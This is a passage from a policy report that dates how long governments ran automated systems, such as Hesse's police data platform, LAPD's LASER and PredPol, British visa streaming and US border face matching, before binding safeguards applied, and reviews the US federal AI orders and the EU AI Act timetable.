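On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court held that this provision, and a similar one in Hamburg, violated the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to control information about themselves. It reasoned that automated analysis is a separate intrusion from the original data collection, because it can produce new knowledge about people, including people nobody suspects. Using more data or more powerful methods requires a stronger justification. Deep analysis requires a concrete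 danger to something as important as life or liberty, unless the legislature narrows the data and the methods. Hesse's law allowed analysis to help prevent a broad range of crimes without requiring such a danger.

The court struck down Hamburg's provision, which the police had never used. It let Hesse continue under strict interim conditions, but only until 30 September 2023. Hesse's parliament passed a new law in June that took effect in July. Bavaria legislated for its own platform in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg did so in November 2025, months after its police had signed a contract with Palantir. Both laws authorise and limit the analysis, and civil liberties lawyers have challenged Bavaria's in the same court.

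The deadline largely explains why Hesse acted quickly. Its police stood to lose a tool they used thousands of times a year, so the government needed a new law more urgently than the plaintiffs did. After Bridges, the British police could keep their cameras by editing a policy, so ministers faced no such pressure.

Hesse's lag ends on the day of the judgment, because the interim conditions limited the platform immediately and the court's standard binds every later system of this kind. The 2018 law does not count as the end of the lag, for the same reason that SyRI's decree did not.

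### LASER and PredPol in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department started two prediction programmes in 2011. In one of them, LASER, officers gave people points for gang membership, parole or probation, and past arrests involving guns or violence, plus a point for each recent police stop. They then put the highest scorers on a list of "chronic offenders" for extra attention. This created a feedback loop, because the extra attention led to more stops, which raised people's scores.

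PredPol scored places. It marked boxes of about 150 metres by 150 metres where crime was most likely that day, using a formula that researchers adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ is the expected number of crimes per day in a box, μ is its usual rate, and each past crime at time tᵢ adds a boost that fades. θ sets the size of the boost and ω how fast it fades. As an invented example, suppose a box usually has 0.05 burglaries a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. A burglary today raises the expected rate to 0.08, and after ten days the extra 0.03 has shrunk to about 0.01. The formula uses no information about individuals, but its estimates are based only on crimes that somebody reported or the police recorded.

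In March 2019 the department's inspector general reported that officers had applied LASER's criteria inconsistently. About 44 per cent of the listed people in the review's sample had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The inspector general also could not tell whether PredPol reduced crime. The department ended LASER in April 2019. It ended PredPol in April 2020, and the police chief cited the pandemic's effect on the budget.

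Los Angeles never adopted a binding rule on either programme, so both are right-censored at cancellation. The city could have banned predictive policing by ordinance after ending the programmes, as Santa Cruz, another Californian city that had used PredPol, did in June 2020.

### The cases by date

As in the tables for tax and benefits, a lag counted from a year alone starts at the end of that year.

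| Case | T0, first live use | T1, disclosure | T2, official finding | T3, adoption | T4, application | T5, compliance | Headline lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK live facial recognition | 2015 | 2015 | October 2019 at the latest | None | None | None | At least 10.9 years, right-censored |
| FBI face searches | 2011 | 2016 at the latest | 2016 | None | None | None | At least 14.9 years, right-censored |
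| Washington State | 2014 at the latest | 2014 | None | 31 March 2020 | 1 July 2021 | Not established | At least 6.5 years, completed |
| San Francisco | 2017, if the mugshot software counts | 2019 | None | May 2019 | Mid-2019 | Doubtful | About 1.5 years, or a preventive ban |
| Hesse data platform | 2017 | July 2018 at the latest | 16 February 2023 | 16 February 2023 | 16 February 2023 | Not established | At least 5.1 years, completed |
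| LASER | 2011 | 2018 at the latest | March 2019 | None | None before April 2019 | None | At least 7.2 years, right-censored |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | 2011 | 2012 at the latest | March 2019 | None | None before April 2020 | None | At least 8.2 years, right-censored |

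## How long has it taken in migration and border control?

Britain, Canada and the United States have used software to sort visa applicants or match travellers' faces since the mid-2010s. None of the five cases with the best-documented dates has yet led to a binding safeguard. Britain withdrew its visa tool in 2020 when campaigners sued, but kept using others. Canada wrote detailed rules that officials must follow but applicants cannot enforce. The United States adopted a regulation on face matching at its borders after more than nine years of use, but the regulation expanded the practice.

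### Britain's visa streaming tool

From 2015 the Home Office, the British interior ministry, used a program that marked visa applications green, amber or red. An official still decided every case, but officials checked green applications quickly and gave red ones closer, more sceptical scrutiny. Red applications took longer and were refused far more often.

Nationality was one of the inputs. The Home Office kept an unpublished list of nationalities it considered higher-risk, and holding one of those passports raised an applicant's score. For some nationalities, that was enough to get the application rated red. Officials had put this bias into the software, which had not learned it from data. British equality law forbids most discrimination by nationality but exempts immigration officials when a minister has authorised it.

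The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, took the Home Office to court with the help of Foxglove, a group that litigates over technology. They argued that the tool was racist and that it reinforced itself, because past refusals helped determine which nationalities went on the list. In an invented example, two countries, one rated red and the other green, each send 1,000 applicants of equal merit, of whom 50 have clear grounds for refusal and 150 are doubtful. Officials refuse the 50 in both groups, but they look harder at the red group and refuse its doubtful cases too. The refusal rates are then 20 per cent for red and 5 per cent for green, which looks like proof that the red label was right. Police in Los Angeles created the same kind of loop with LASER.

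The official inspector of borders and immigration warned in 2017 that the tool's colour rating could in effect become the decision. Rules on decisions made "solely" by a machine gave applicants no protection, because an official signed every refusal. In August 2020, before any hearing, the Home Office agreed to stop using the tool on the 7th and to redesign the process, but it did not accept the claimants' allegations.

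The claimants got what they wanted, but no judge ruled, so the case set no standard for other tools. The Home Office had already been using software since 2019 to pick out couples whose marriages might be shams, and its own equality assessment showed that the software flagged Greek, Albanian, Bulgarian and Romanian couples unusually often. Another program, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, recommends which people officials should pursue for removal and similar action. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 showed that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected a recommendation but not if they accepted it, which makes accepting easier. In 2025 the Home Office also published a trial of generative AI that summarised asylum interviews. It saved officials about 23 minutes a case, but 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references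 to the interview and had to be removed.

Since February 2024, UK central government departments have had to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, a Computer Weekly opinion piece from early 2025, counted only 47 records, over half of them published that year. It also warned that a data bill would allow many fully automated decisions that European data protection rules had restricted. Parliament passed the bill in June 2025.

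These programs do different jobs from the visa tool, so the tool is counted as cancelled, with a wait for binding safeguards of at least 4.6 years. If the programs were counted as upgrades of the tool, its wait would still be increasing.

### Canada's directive

In 2018, Canada's immigration department began using software to sort online visitor visa applications by complexity, first those from China and then those from India. The software used rules derived from officers' past decisions and some that officers wrote. For the simplest files, it approved the applicant's eligibility, and an officer then checked only for criminal or security problems. Officers assessed all the others in full. The software could not refuse anyone, which makes it less harsh than the British tool, though people it does not approve still wait longer. In January 2022 the department extended it to all visitor visa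 applications from abroad.

In September 2018 the Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, and the university's human rights programme published *Bots at the Gate*, by Petra Molnar and Lex Gill. It described Canadian government work on predictive tools for immigration going back to at least 2014. Molnar and Gill asked the government to freeze new systems until it had a binding standard, and to create an independent body to oversee such systems.

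The Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had to comply a year later. Officials had been circulating drafts before the report came out, so the report cannot have prompted the directive, though it may have helped get it adopted.

The directive uses a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, to assign each system a level. The answers produce a raw score, which is a percentage of the maximum possible impact. A score of up to 25 per cent is level I, up to 50 is level II, up to 75 is level III, and anything higher is level IV. A department that scores at least 80 per cent on its precautions may deduct 15 per cent from the raw score. A human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, but the software may make it at levels I and II. A system with a raw score of 56 per cent would start at level III, but the deduction would move it to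 level II, and a human would no longer have to make the final decision. The visa triage system was rated level II.

The directive is binding only within government. It was issued by the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that controls departments' money and staffing, and not enacted by Parliament. No outside regulator enforces it, and a visa applicant cannot overturn a refusal by showing that the department skipped its assessment. The Federal Court reviews whether the refusal was reasonable and the process fair, under general law. In *Haghshenas* (2023), it upheld a refusal made with the help of Chinook, a spreadsheet tool for handling applications in bulk, because an officer had made the decision. The department considers Chinook to be outside the directive.

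*Towards a Considered Use of AI Technologies in Government*, a 2023 survey by the Institute on Governance, a Canadian non-profit, covers 24 projects and frameworks. It describes the guidance as robust for decisions about a specific client but not necessarily for other uses. Those other uses include much of migration control, such as watchlists, risk alerts and the choice of whom to investigate.

Departments were also slow to comply. They had to publish their assessments, but had published only a handful by the end of 2021. By April 2024 they had published 18, and researchers at Western University in Ontario had listed 303 automated tools in the federal government. Many of the 303 make no decisions about people, so the number of missing assessments is unknown. The directive covered only systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, which excluded the visa pilots. The immigration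 department published an assessment when it extended the triage in 2022.

A revision in April 2023 extended the directive to decisions about public servants, strengthened the requirements on bias testing and explanation, and gave existing systems a year to comply. Another revision, in June 2025, allowed a further year to meet its new requirements. Neither gave applicants a way to enforce the rules.

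The internal directive took at least 1.2 years to arrive if the count ends in April 2020, or three if it ends with the triage's own assessment. By June 2025, the wait for a binding safeguard had reached at least 6.5 years. The Treasury Board was still amending the directive, and no statute had replaced it.

### Face matching at American airports

In June 2016 US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began photographing passengers as they boarded a daily flight from Atlanta to Tokyo. The system has since spread to airports across the country. Before a flight, software collects the passport and visa photographs of everyone on the passenger list. A camera at the gate photographs each traveller, and the software compares the picture with that small set. If it finds no match, staff check the passport by hand.

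Congress had sought this kind of system, or something close to it, for two decades. It ordered an automated record of entries and exits in 1996 and later added a requirement for biometrics, which are measurements of the body such as fingerprints or faces. The statutes required the department to build the system but did not set an accuracy standard or provide recourse for wrongly matched travellers.

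The Government Accountability Office reported in September 2020 that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had audited only one of its airline partners and that CBP's privacy notices were often missing or incomplete. The Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, proposed a regulation that November and published the final version on 27 October 2025. It took effect on 26 December.

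The regulation lets CBP photograph all non-citizens whenever they enter or leave the United States. It removed the limit of 15 airports and seaports for exit trials and ended exemptions for most children under 14 and people over 79. American citizens can still ask for a manual check. CBP says it deletes their photographs within 12 hours, but it can keep non-citizens' photographs for up to 75 years.

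If the regulation counts as a binding safeguard, the lag was 9.5 years. But the regulation expands the system and gives non-citizens no right to contest a match, so the lag is at least 9.5 years.

### Face scanning on the street

Facial recognition software at an airport gate has to tell one traveller from a few hundred others, but in the street there may be no such shortlist. Immigration officers in the United States have used an app called Mobile Fortify since May 2025. An officer photographs someone with a phone, and the app searches government databases for the same face. The news site 404 Media, which revealed the app that June, reported that the search covered some 200 million photographs.

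The more photographs the software searches, the more false matches it is likely to produce. Suppose it wrongly matches two strangers once in 10 million comparisons, an invented rate. The expected number of false matches is then 0.00003 in a search against 300 passengers and 20 in a search against 200 million photographs. A higher match threshold would reduce the number of false matches, but the software would miss many more true matches when searching with a poor outdoor photograph.

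No statute or published regulation covered the app before officers began using it. In October 2025, 404 Media reported that, according to internal documents, people could not refuse a scan and the government would keep the photographs, including those of citizens, for 15 years. Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026, alleging that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times.

The main constraint is a White House memorandum, another order that binds only inside government. It gives agencies until 3 April 2026 to test high-impact AI, assess its effects and offer appeals, or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the Mobile Fortify app as one of the most controversial high-impact uses at Homeland Security, and reports that the department had posted no updated inventory after the deadline. A partial government shutdown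 had limited the department's work for over 50 days, though agencies had had a year's notice. Without the updated inventory, outsiders could not check whether anyone had tested the app.

In Britain, by contrast, the Home Office published a policy before its immigration officers began using live facial recognition, which the police also use. The Home Office first outlined its *Live Facial Recognition Legal Mandate* (2026), which states the powers it relies on, in March 2025 and finished it that October. It released the policy on 5 November. The following week, it put up cameras for three days at Holyhead, the Welsh port for ferries from Ireland, as PublicTechnology's *Home Office trials live facial recognition to catch returning deportees* (2025) had announced.

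The initial aim was narrow. The Home Office's *IE Facial Recognition Policy V2.0*, from February 2026, covers "a specified UK port or ports" and two groups: people returning in breach of a deportation order and people wanted on a warrant for an immigration-related crime. Version 2.3, dated 8 October, widened the scope to administrative as well as criminal enforcement, according to the Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). News emerged in early November that the Home Office was considering cameras at transport hubs and public events. Tech Times UK's *UK Could Use Facial Recognition Cameras to Identify Visa Overstayers* (2026) reported that their use could extend to people who had outstayed their visas.

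The October policy restricts who can go on a watchlist, requires a specific justification and authorisation for each deployment, and forbids officers to act on an automated alert alone. These limits are useful, but the last guards against only one kind of mistake. An officer comparing two photographs can spot a wrong match, but not an error in the file behind them, such as a person with valid leave to remain being listed as an overstayer. The3million, a group for EU citizens in Britain, raised this problem, pointing to earlier errors in electronic visa records.

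On 25 and 26 November 2026, immigration officers and Greater Manchester Police ran a joint operation using live facial recognition in Piccadilly Gardens, central Manchester. Right to Remain's *How we resisted Immigration Enforcement and police using live facial recognition surveillance* (2026) describes what campaigners saw when they went to monitor it. Officers stopped the wrong person before stopping another in a similar black jacket. The signs stood beside the vans, so cameras could scan people before they were close enough to read them, and the text still referred to people "attempting to enter the UK". The campaigners saw police arrests on the first day but no immigration arrests. They opposed the operation and intervened in stops, so their account is partisan, but the position and wording of the signs are easy to check.

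Right to Remain calls Manchester the first official use of the technology in immigration enforcement. The Holyhead deployment is a better starting point, because passengers there walked past cameras that were being used to find real people.

The planned British law on police facial recognition might cover immigration officers too. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the government promises a framework for law enforcement "and other public bodies". But in its announcement the same day, it said the new watchdog would oversee police use. Until a bill appears, nobody can tell whether the watchdog could take immigration officers to court.

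### What sets migration apart

Most people subject to these systems cannot vote in the country that runs them, which may help explain slow safeguards. A visa applicant in Lagos has no member of the British Parliament to complain to. The American regulation fits this explanation well, since citizens keep a manual check and quick deletion while non-citizens get neither, but it is weak evidence about delay. The people Robodebt targeted could vote and still waited years, and Commonwealth citizens living in Britain can vote in its general elections. Face scanning in a city square also covers everyone who walks past, including voters, so if votes matter a great deal, safeguards should arrive sooner for street scanning than for visa software. This will be worth checking in a few years.

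The evidence on exemptions is firmer because they are written into law. Besides the equality exemption for nationality, Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 let officials deny people rights, such as access to their own files, where granting them would hamper immigration control. Courts ruled that exemption unlawful in 2021 and its replacement unlawful in 2023, both times because it lacked adequate safeguards. The US Privacy Act protects only citizens and permanent residents. The EU has given its large border databases extra time to meet its AI rules. Exemptions of this kind make it harder for people to discover a system, which delays every later step towards safeguards. In 2016 Canada's border agency compared the faces of travellers at Toronto's main airport with photographs of people it had deported, and the public learned of the trial only in 2021.

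Wide discretion may matter most, because immigration statutes give ministers and officers broad powers to examine people and refuse them entry, so an agency can usually add software without asking the legislature. Canada's immigration act expressly allows an officer to use an automated system to make a decision. British passport photographs are an extreme case, since the guidance the Home Office (2026) issued in August for staff who search them bases the processing on the Royal Prerogative, a power that ministers hold without any statute. The Home Office also moved its cameras from a ferry port to a city square in barely a year by reissuing its own documents.

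Broad agency discretion delays binding safeguards only where the law allows it. Finland's law does not, because the constitution requires a statute for any use of public power. The parliamentary objections that led to Finland's 2023 law began with a bill on immigration decisions.

### The cases by date

For systems without a safeguard, the count ends when the system was withdrawn or on the last date it was documented as having none. As in the earlier tables, if only the month or year of a launch is known, the count starts at the end of that month or year.

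| Date | UK visa streaming | Canadian visa triage | US border face matching | Mobile Fortify | UK immigration face scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, first live use | 2015 | 2018 | June 2016 | May 2025 | November 2025 (Holyhead) |
| T1, disclosure | 2017 at the latest | About September 2018 | 2016 | June 2025 | 5 November 2025 |
| T2, official finding | 2017, a warning | None established | September 2020 at the latest | None established | None established |
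| T3, adoption | None | None; internal directive April 2019 | None; regulation of October 2025 widens use | None; internal memorandum April 2025 | None |
| T4, application | None before withdrawal on 7 August 2020 | None by June 2025; directive from April 2020 for new systems | None by 26 December 2025 | None by April 2026 | None by 6 December 2026 |
| T5, compliance | None | Partial, with the directive only | None | Not established, with the memorandum only | None |
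| Headline lag | At least 4.6 years, right-censored | At least 6.5 years, right-censored | At least 9.5 years, right-censored | At least 0.8 years, right-censored | At least 1 year, right-censored |

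## How long after adoption does a rule take hold?

The wait for a rule to take hold after adoption can be as long as the wait for its adoption. The European Union negotiated its AI Act for a little over three years, then gave public authorities about six more to bring the high-risk systems they already use into compliance. In December 2020, the White House ordered US federal agencies to follow principles for trustworthy AI. The first firm deadline for agencies to meet concrete safeguards or switch a system off was 3 April 2026, and some gave no sign of having met it.

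The American orders are internally binding directives, so this report does not count them as ending any headline lag. They are still worth following closely because agencies had to report publicly on their own compliance, and few other rules have produced such a record.

### The first American orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960 on 3 December 2020. It set nine principles for federal AI, including accuracy, transparency and regular monitoring, and required most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The AI in Government Act, passed the same month, gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) until October 2021 to issue guidance on how agencies should use AI.

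In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, the Stanford researchers Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) broke the order, the Act and an earlier order from 2019 on American leadership in AI into 45 separate instructions. They searched public records for evidence of each one in October and November 2022, nearly two years after the later order, and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where an instruction was vague. They could confirm that agencies had carried out fewer than 40 per cent of the instructions, and for 26 of the 45 they could not tell either way. The government had met none of the Act's four instructions that carried a deadline, including the one for OMB's guidance.

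For two of the instructions, the researchers could count how many agencies complied. The 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish a plan for AI by May 2021. The researchers judged that this requirement applied to 41 agencies, and 36 of them had not published a plan 18 months after the deadline. The Department of Energy published a plan that had "None" in every section.

The inventories were due in March 2022. Of 220 agencies, 168 had not published one, but many of those may have had no AI to list. Among the 49 agencies that an earlier survey had found using machine learning, 23 (47 per cent) had no inventory. Some inventories also had large gaps. The Department of Homeland Security left out the face matching at American airports, even though that system had its own public website and six published privacy assessments.

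The study measures only what agencies published, so some may have tested their software without telling anyone. The researchers attribute the poor results mainly to a shortage of technical staff and leadership, made worse by vague drafting. Lack of attention may have contributed as much. After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies had posted an inventory or an explanation by the time the paper appeared in August 2023. Listing one's own software takes little expertise, so these agencies could probably have done it on time. The researchers also say officials may not have expected the order to last because the president signed it weeks before leaving office.

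### A deadline that moved

OMB issued its guidance, memo M-24-10, in March 2024, about 29 months late. The memo turned the principles into conditions for using AI. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices, such as testing and human oversight, to any AI that could affect people's rights or safety, or stop using it. They could ask OMB for an extension of up to a year.

According to Vota (2026), in *USA*, 206 of the 227 risky uses in the 2024 inventory, or 91 per cent, had extensions. Those figures match an early release of the inventory. The final release listed 2,133 uses in total, and FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* puts the risky share at roughly 16 per cent, or about 340, so the proportion with extensions may have changed. Vota calls the 91 per cent a non-compliance rate, which goes too far, since an agency could need an extension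 because it lacked a single practice. Even so, on these figures only about one in eleven risky uses was ready by the deadline.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced the earlier memo on 3 April 2025, four months into the extensions and before they ran out. It gave agencies another 365 days, so they had two years from the first memo instead of the original eight months.

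The new memo kept most of the old practices and applied them to "high-impact" AI. Before launch, an agency must test the system and assess its likely effects, and someone who did not develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the results, keep the system under human oversight, train the staff who use it, invite feedback, and offer human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. It must stop using any system that does not meet these conditions. The memo covers existing AI as well as new AI, so it is stricter than the EU's law in that respect. But people wronged by a system cannot rely on the memo, since it "does not create rights or obligations for the public".

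### What agencies did by April 2026

Around the deadline, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact uses than any other agency, filled in the compliance questions for all 90 it had in operation, including software that helps doctors review colonoscopies. It moved four others back to development or retired them. The Department of Labor had paused or dropped anything that fell short, and the State Department had retired one pilot.

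Some agencies' compliance was incomplete. NASA assured FedScoop that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's only high-impact system in operation had not yet met every requirement. The agencies reported all of this themselves, so it is weak evidence for T5, the date of compliance.

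Five departments posted no update: Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) had told agencies to update their inventories to reflect the deadline. Justice and Homeland Security matter most here because only Veterans Affairs reports more high-impact uses than they do, and because together they run much of the country's policing and border control.

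Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some AI uses, so they no longer have to meet the minimum practices for those uses. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for an AI records system, and the Department of Energy did it for two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at one of its laboratories.

Relabelling went well beyond those two agencies. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the 2025 inventory contained 110 uses that agencies had labelled as not high-impact, even though OMB presumes uses of that kind to be. High-impact uses made up 12 per cent of the inventory, down from about 16 per cent in the equivalent categories a year earlier. Adding the 110 to the roughly 430 high-impact uses, out of about 3,600 in total, would raise the share to 15 per cent. NASA also lowered the share by listing some 400 research uses it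 had previously left out, but that had a smaller effect. The number of risky uses still rose because the inventory grew so much.

Some of the 110 decisions may be right. OMB's presumption covers broad areas such as law enforcement and benefits, and not every tool in a benefits office is used to decide anything important. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution researcher who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies gave the reason that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. She considers that test extremely narrow.

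### The EU AI Act's timetable

The EU's AI Act is a statute that outside authorities can enforce, so it can end a headline lag. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk. Annex III includes systems that decide who gets public benefits and some used in policing and border control. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight, and public bodies that use these systems also have duties.

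The EU adopted the AI Act on 13 June 2024, and it came into force on 1 August. Its bans on the most harmful practices, which cover both existing and new systems, applied from 2 February 2025, less than eight months after adoption. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I, when the whole Act would be in effect.

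The European Parliament (2026) approved a postponement of the high-risk duties on 16 June 2026, as agreed with the member states. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), signed on 8 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first set of duties would have begun.

Article 111 sets separate dates for systems already in use. Older high-risk systems are exempt from the duties until someone significantly changes their design, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Act also covers large EU databases used for borders, asylum and justice, such as the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to look up wanted people. AI components that go into these databases before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December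 2030 to comply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amendment left both 2030 deadlines unchanged.

The amendment did change which systems count as old. It moved the cut-off for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under the original text, a welfare office that launched a high-risk system in October 2026 would have had to comply from the first day. It now has until August 2030, almost four years. Systems bought after the cut-off can also count as old, because the amending regulation treats every unit of the same type and model as old if one unit was lawfully on the market before that date.

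The table counts T4 − T3, the time from adoption to application, starting on 13 June 2024.

| System | Duties apply: 2024 text | Duties apply: amended text | T4 − T3 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits system in use before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 | 2,241 days (6.1 years) |
| Benefits system launched between 2 August 2026 and 1 December 2027 | From launch | 2 August 2030 | 2,241 days (6.1 years) |
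| New type of benefits system launched on 2 December 2027 | From launch | 2 December 2027 | 1,267 days (3.5 years) |
| AI component of a large border database, in use before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 | 31 December 2030 | 2,392 days (6.5 years) |

The dates for systems already in use hold only if nobody changes the systems' design significantly after the cut-off. They also set an upper limit on the wait, since an agency may comply early.

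France has used its benefits score since about 2010. If the Act covers the score and no other rule on automated decisions does, the lag from first use until a binding safeguard applies will reach 19.6 years in August 2030, and the last six of those years will have come after the EU adopted it.

### Four ways a rule loses time

Transition periods, legacy clauses, waivers and narrow definitions can delay a rule from taking hold. The law sets dates for the first two, so anyone can measure the delay. Waivers and narrow definitions usually leave the official dates unchanged but exclude particular systems from the rule.

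**Transition periods** give everyone time to prepare, but their length bears little relation to the work involved. Michigan allowed 90 days before its human-review law applied, Germany five and a half months for its tax rules, Washington State 15 months for its facial recognition rules and Australia two years for its privacy duty. Australian agencies have to add some sentences to a privacy policy, while Michigan's needed staff to review every fraud finding, although the state had already changed its practice by then. A long transition also leaves time for lobbying and second thoughts, and the EU changed its start date during its own.

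**Legacy clauses** exempt systems that are already running, or give them more time to comply. Canada's directive exempted the visa pilots because they predated it. These clauses give agencies a reason to launch before the cut-off. They can also discourage improvement, because under the EU's version a significant redesign after the cut-off ends the extra time. An office that wants to replace a biased model in 2028 may find it cheaper to keep the old one until 2030. The harm is greatest where software stays in use longest, and government departments are known for keeping old software.

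Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for an individual system if following it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work. The officer must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and reconfirm it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. The 2024 extensions also excused agencies, but only temporarily. Pilots are separately exempt from the minimum practices if they are small, short and certified by the same officer, and people should be able to opt out of them where possible.

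Agencies have hardly used the new waivers. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) found about 20 agency compliance plans in autumn 2025. Nearly all described a waiver procedure, but none confirmed granting one. By April 2026, FedScoop had identified one waiver in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Department of Energy did not class as high-impact.

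A waiver usually removes one required practice and has to be renewed every year. A finding that a system is not high-impact, as with the 110 relabelled uses, removes all of them and stands until somebody chooses to revisit it. An agency that wants to avoid the work therefore has good reason to argue that its system is not high-impact. This does not prove that any particular decision was made in bad faith, but a small number of waivers is poor evidence that agencies are complying.

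A narrow definition can keep a rule from covering a system at all. The "principal basis" test resembles the older European rules on decisions made "solely" by a machine, but it reaches further, since a use can be high-impact even if a human oversees it. The test is hard to apply because most government AI advises an official, and nobody can easily say how much of the decision came from the advice. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

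M-25-21 also excludes software "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". That would probably exclude a federal system that used logic trees, as MiDAS did, or averaging, as Robodebt did. The EU's definition is similarly limited to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce their output. A model like Cnaf's, whose weights come from past files, is more likely to be covered. These exclusions matter a good deal because so much government software is rule-based.

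The EU also allows a form of relabelling. Under certain conditions, the developer of a system on the Annex III list can conclude that it poses no significant risk, document the reasons and register it as not high-risk. The 2026 amendment kept the registration but dropped the short public summary of the developer's reasons, so outsiders will find these decisions harder to check.

If an agency relabels a system or grants a waiver so that a rule doesn't apply to it, that system has no T4 in a count of lags, whatever date appears in the rule. Using the rule's general start date would make the government look faster than it was for the people subject to that system.

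### The case for transition time

Governments have good reasons not to apply a rule immediately. Benefits software processes payments as well as flagging suspected fraud, so an office that has to switch it off at short notice may leave claimants without money. Testing for bias takes data and staff that an agency may not have. If there is no agreed standard for an adequate test, agencies will spend public money on methods they later have to replace, and regulators in different countries will set different requirements.

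The EU relied mainly on this last argument. In the preamble to the amendment, the European Parliament and Council explain that the technical standards developers were meant to follow were late, as were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the Act. Keeping the August 2026 date would have raised costs out of proportion to the benefit.

However, the argument covers only some of the duties. An agency does not need a European standard to tell people that it is using a high-risk system or to name a trained person to oversee it, yet the amendment postponed these duties along with the technical ones. Member states were also responsible for part of the delay, because they missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and the delay gave their own public bodies more time to comply.

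American experience also gives some reason to doubt that agencies use extra time well. In their 2025 compliance plans, many cited the same obstacles as the year before, chiefly poor data, outdated computer systems and a lack of skilled staff. The Department of Energy repeated its earlier description almost word for word. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that by the April 2026 deadline agencies had known the substance of the practices for two years. Veterans Affairs, which had the most to do, did at least report on every system.

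A better design would apply the easier duties first. Duties to give notice and name a responsible person could apply within months, as Michigan's human-review rule did, while testing requirements wait for standards. The Act already does something similar with its bans, which took effect long before the rest. A fixed final date for old systems also helps if legislators do not move it. The EU has so far kept the 2030 date for public authorities, and whether it keeps that date in the next round of amendments will matter more to people already subject to these systems than the change made in 2026.

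## What do the cases show when they are put together?

Of the 19 government systems in the dated cases, five came under a binding safeguard, agencies or courts ended six before one applied, and eight were still running without one when last documented. The typical wait is longer than the finished cases suggest, but too few waits have ended to say exactly how long.

### The 19 cases

The table lists the cases from the shortest wait to the longest. In "completed" cases, a binding safeguard began to apply. In "right-censored" cases, the system was still running without one when the count stopped. In "cancelled" cases, the system ended before one applied.

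| Case | Years from first use | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, automated tax assessments | 0 | Completed |
| US, Mobile Fortify | 0.8 | Right-censored |
| UK, immigration face scanning | 1.0 | Right-censored |
| Australia, aged care tool | 1.1 | Right-censored |
| Michigan, MiDAS | 3.5 | Completed |
| Australia, Robodebt | 3.9 | Cancelled |
| Finland, automated tax decisions | 4.3 | Completed |
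| UK, visa streaming | 4.6 | Cancelled |
| Hesse, police data platform | 5.1 | Completed |
| Netherlands, SyRI | 5.4 | Cancelled |
| Netherlands, childcare benefit model | 6.0 | Cancelled |
| Canada, visa triage | 6.5 | Right-censored |
| Washington State, police facial recognition | 6.5 | Completed |
| Los Angeles, LASER | 7.2 | Cancelled |
| Los Angeles, PredPol | 8.2 | Cancelled |
| US, border face matching | 9.5 | Right-censored |
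| UK, police live facial recognition | 10.9 | Right-censored |
| US, FBI face searches | 14.9 | Right-censored |
| France, family benefits score | 15.2 | Right-censored |

San Francisco is not in the table because it is unclear whether its police ever acted on the software that the city banned. Most of the waits are minimums, but SyRI's is a maximum. For four of the running systems, the count stops at the last date when someone documented that they lacked a safeguard. If they still lack one, they would add just under four years to the 114.6-year total.

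The British entries depend on a judgement that no binding safeguards cover them yet. Open Rights Group's *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be* (2026), a September statement by the campaign group, supports this. In it, the group's director complained that there were no "effective and coherent mandatory rules" to make public sector AI respect human rights.

### Why an average of the finished cases is too short

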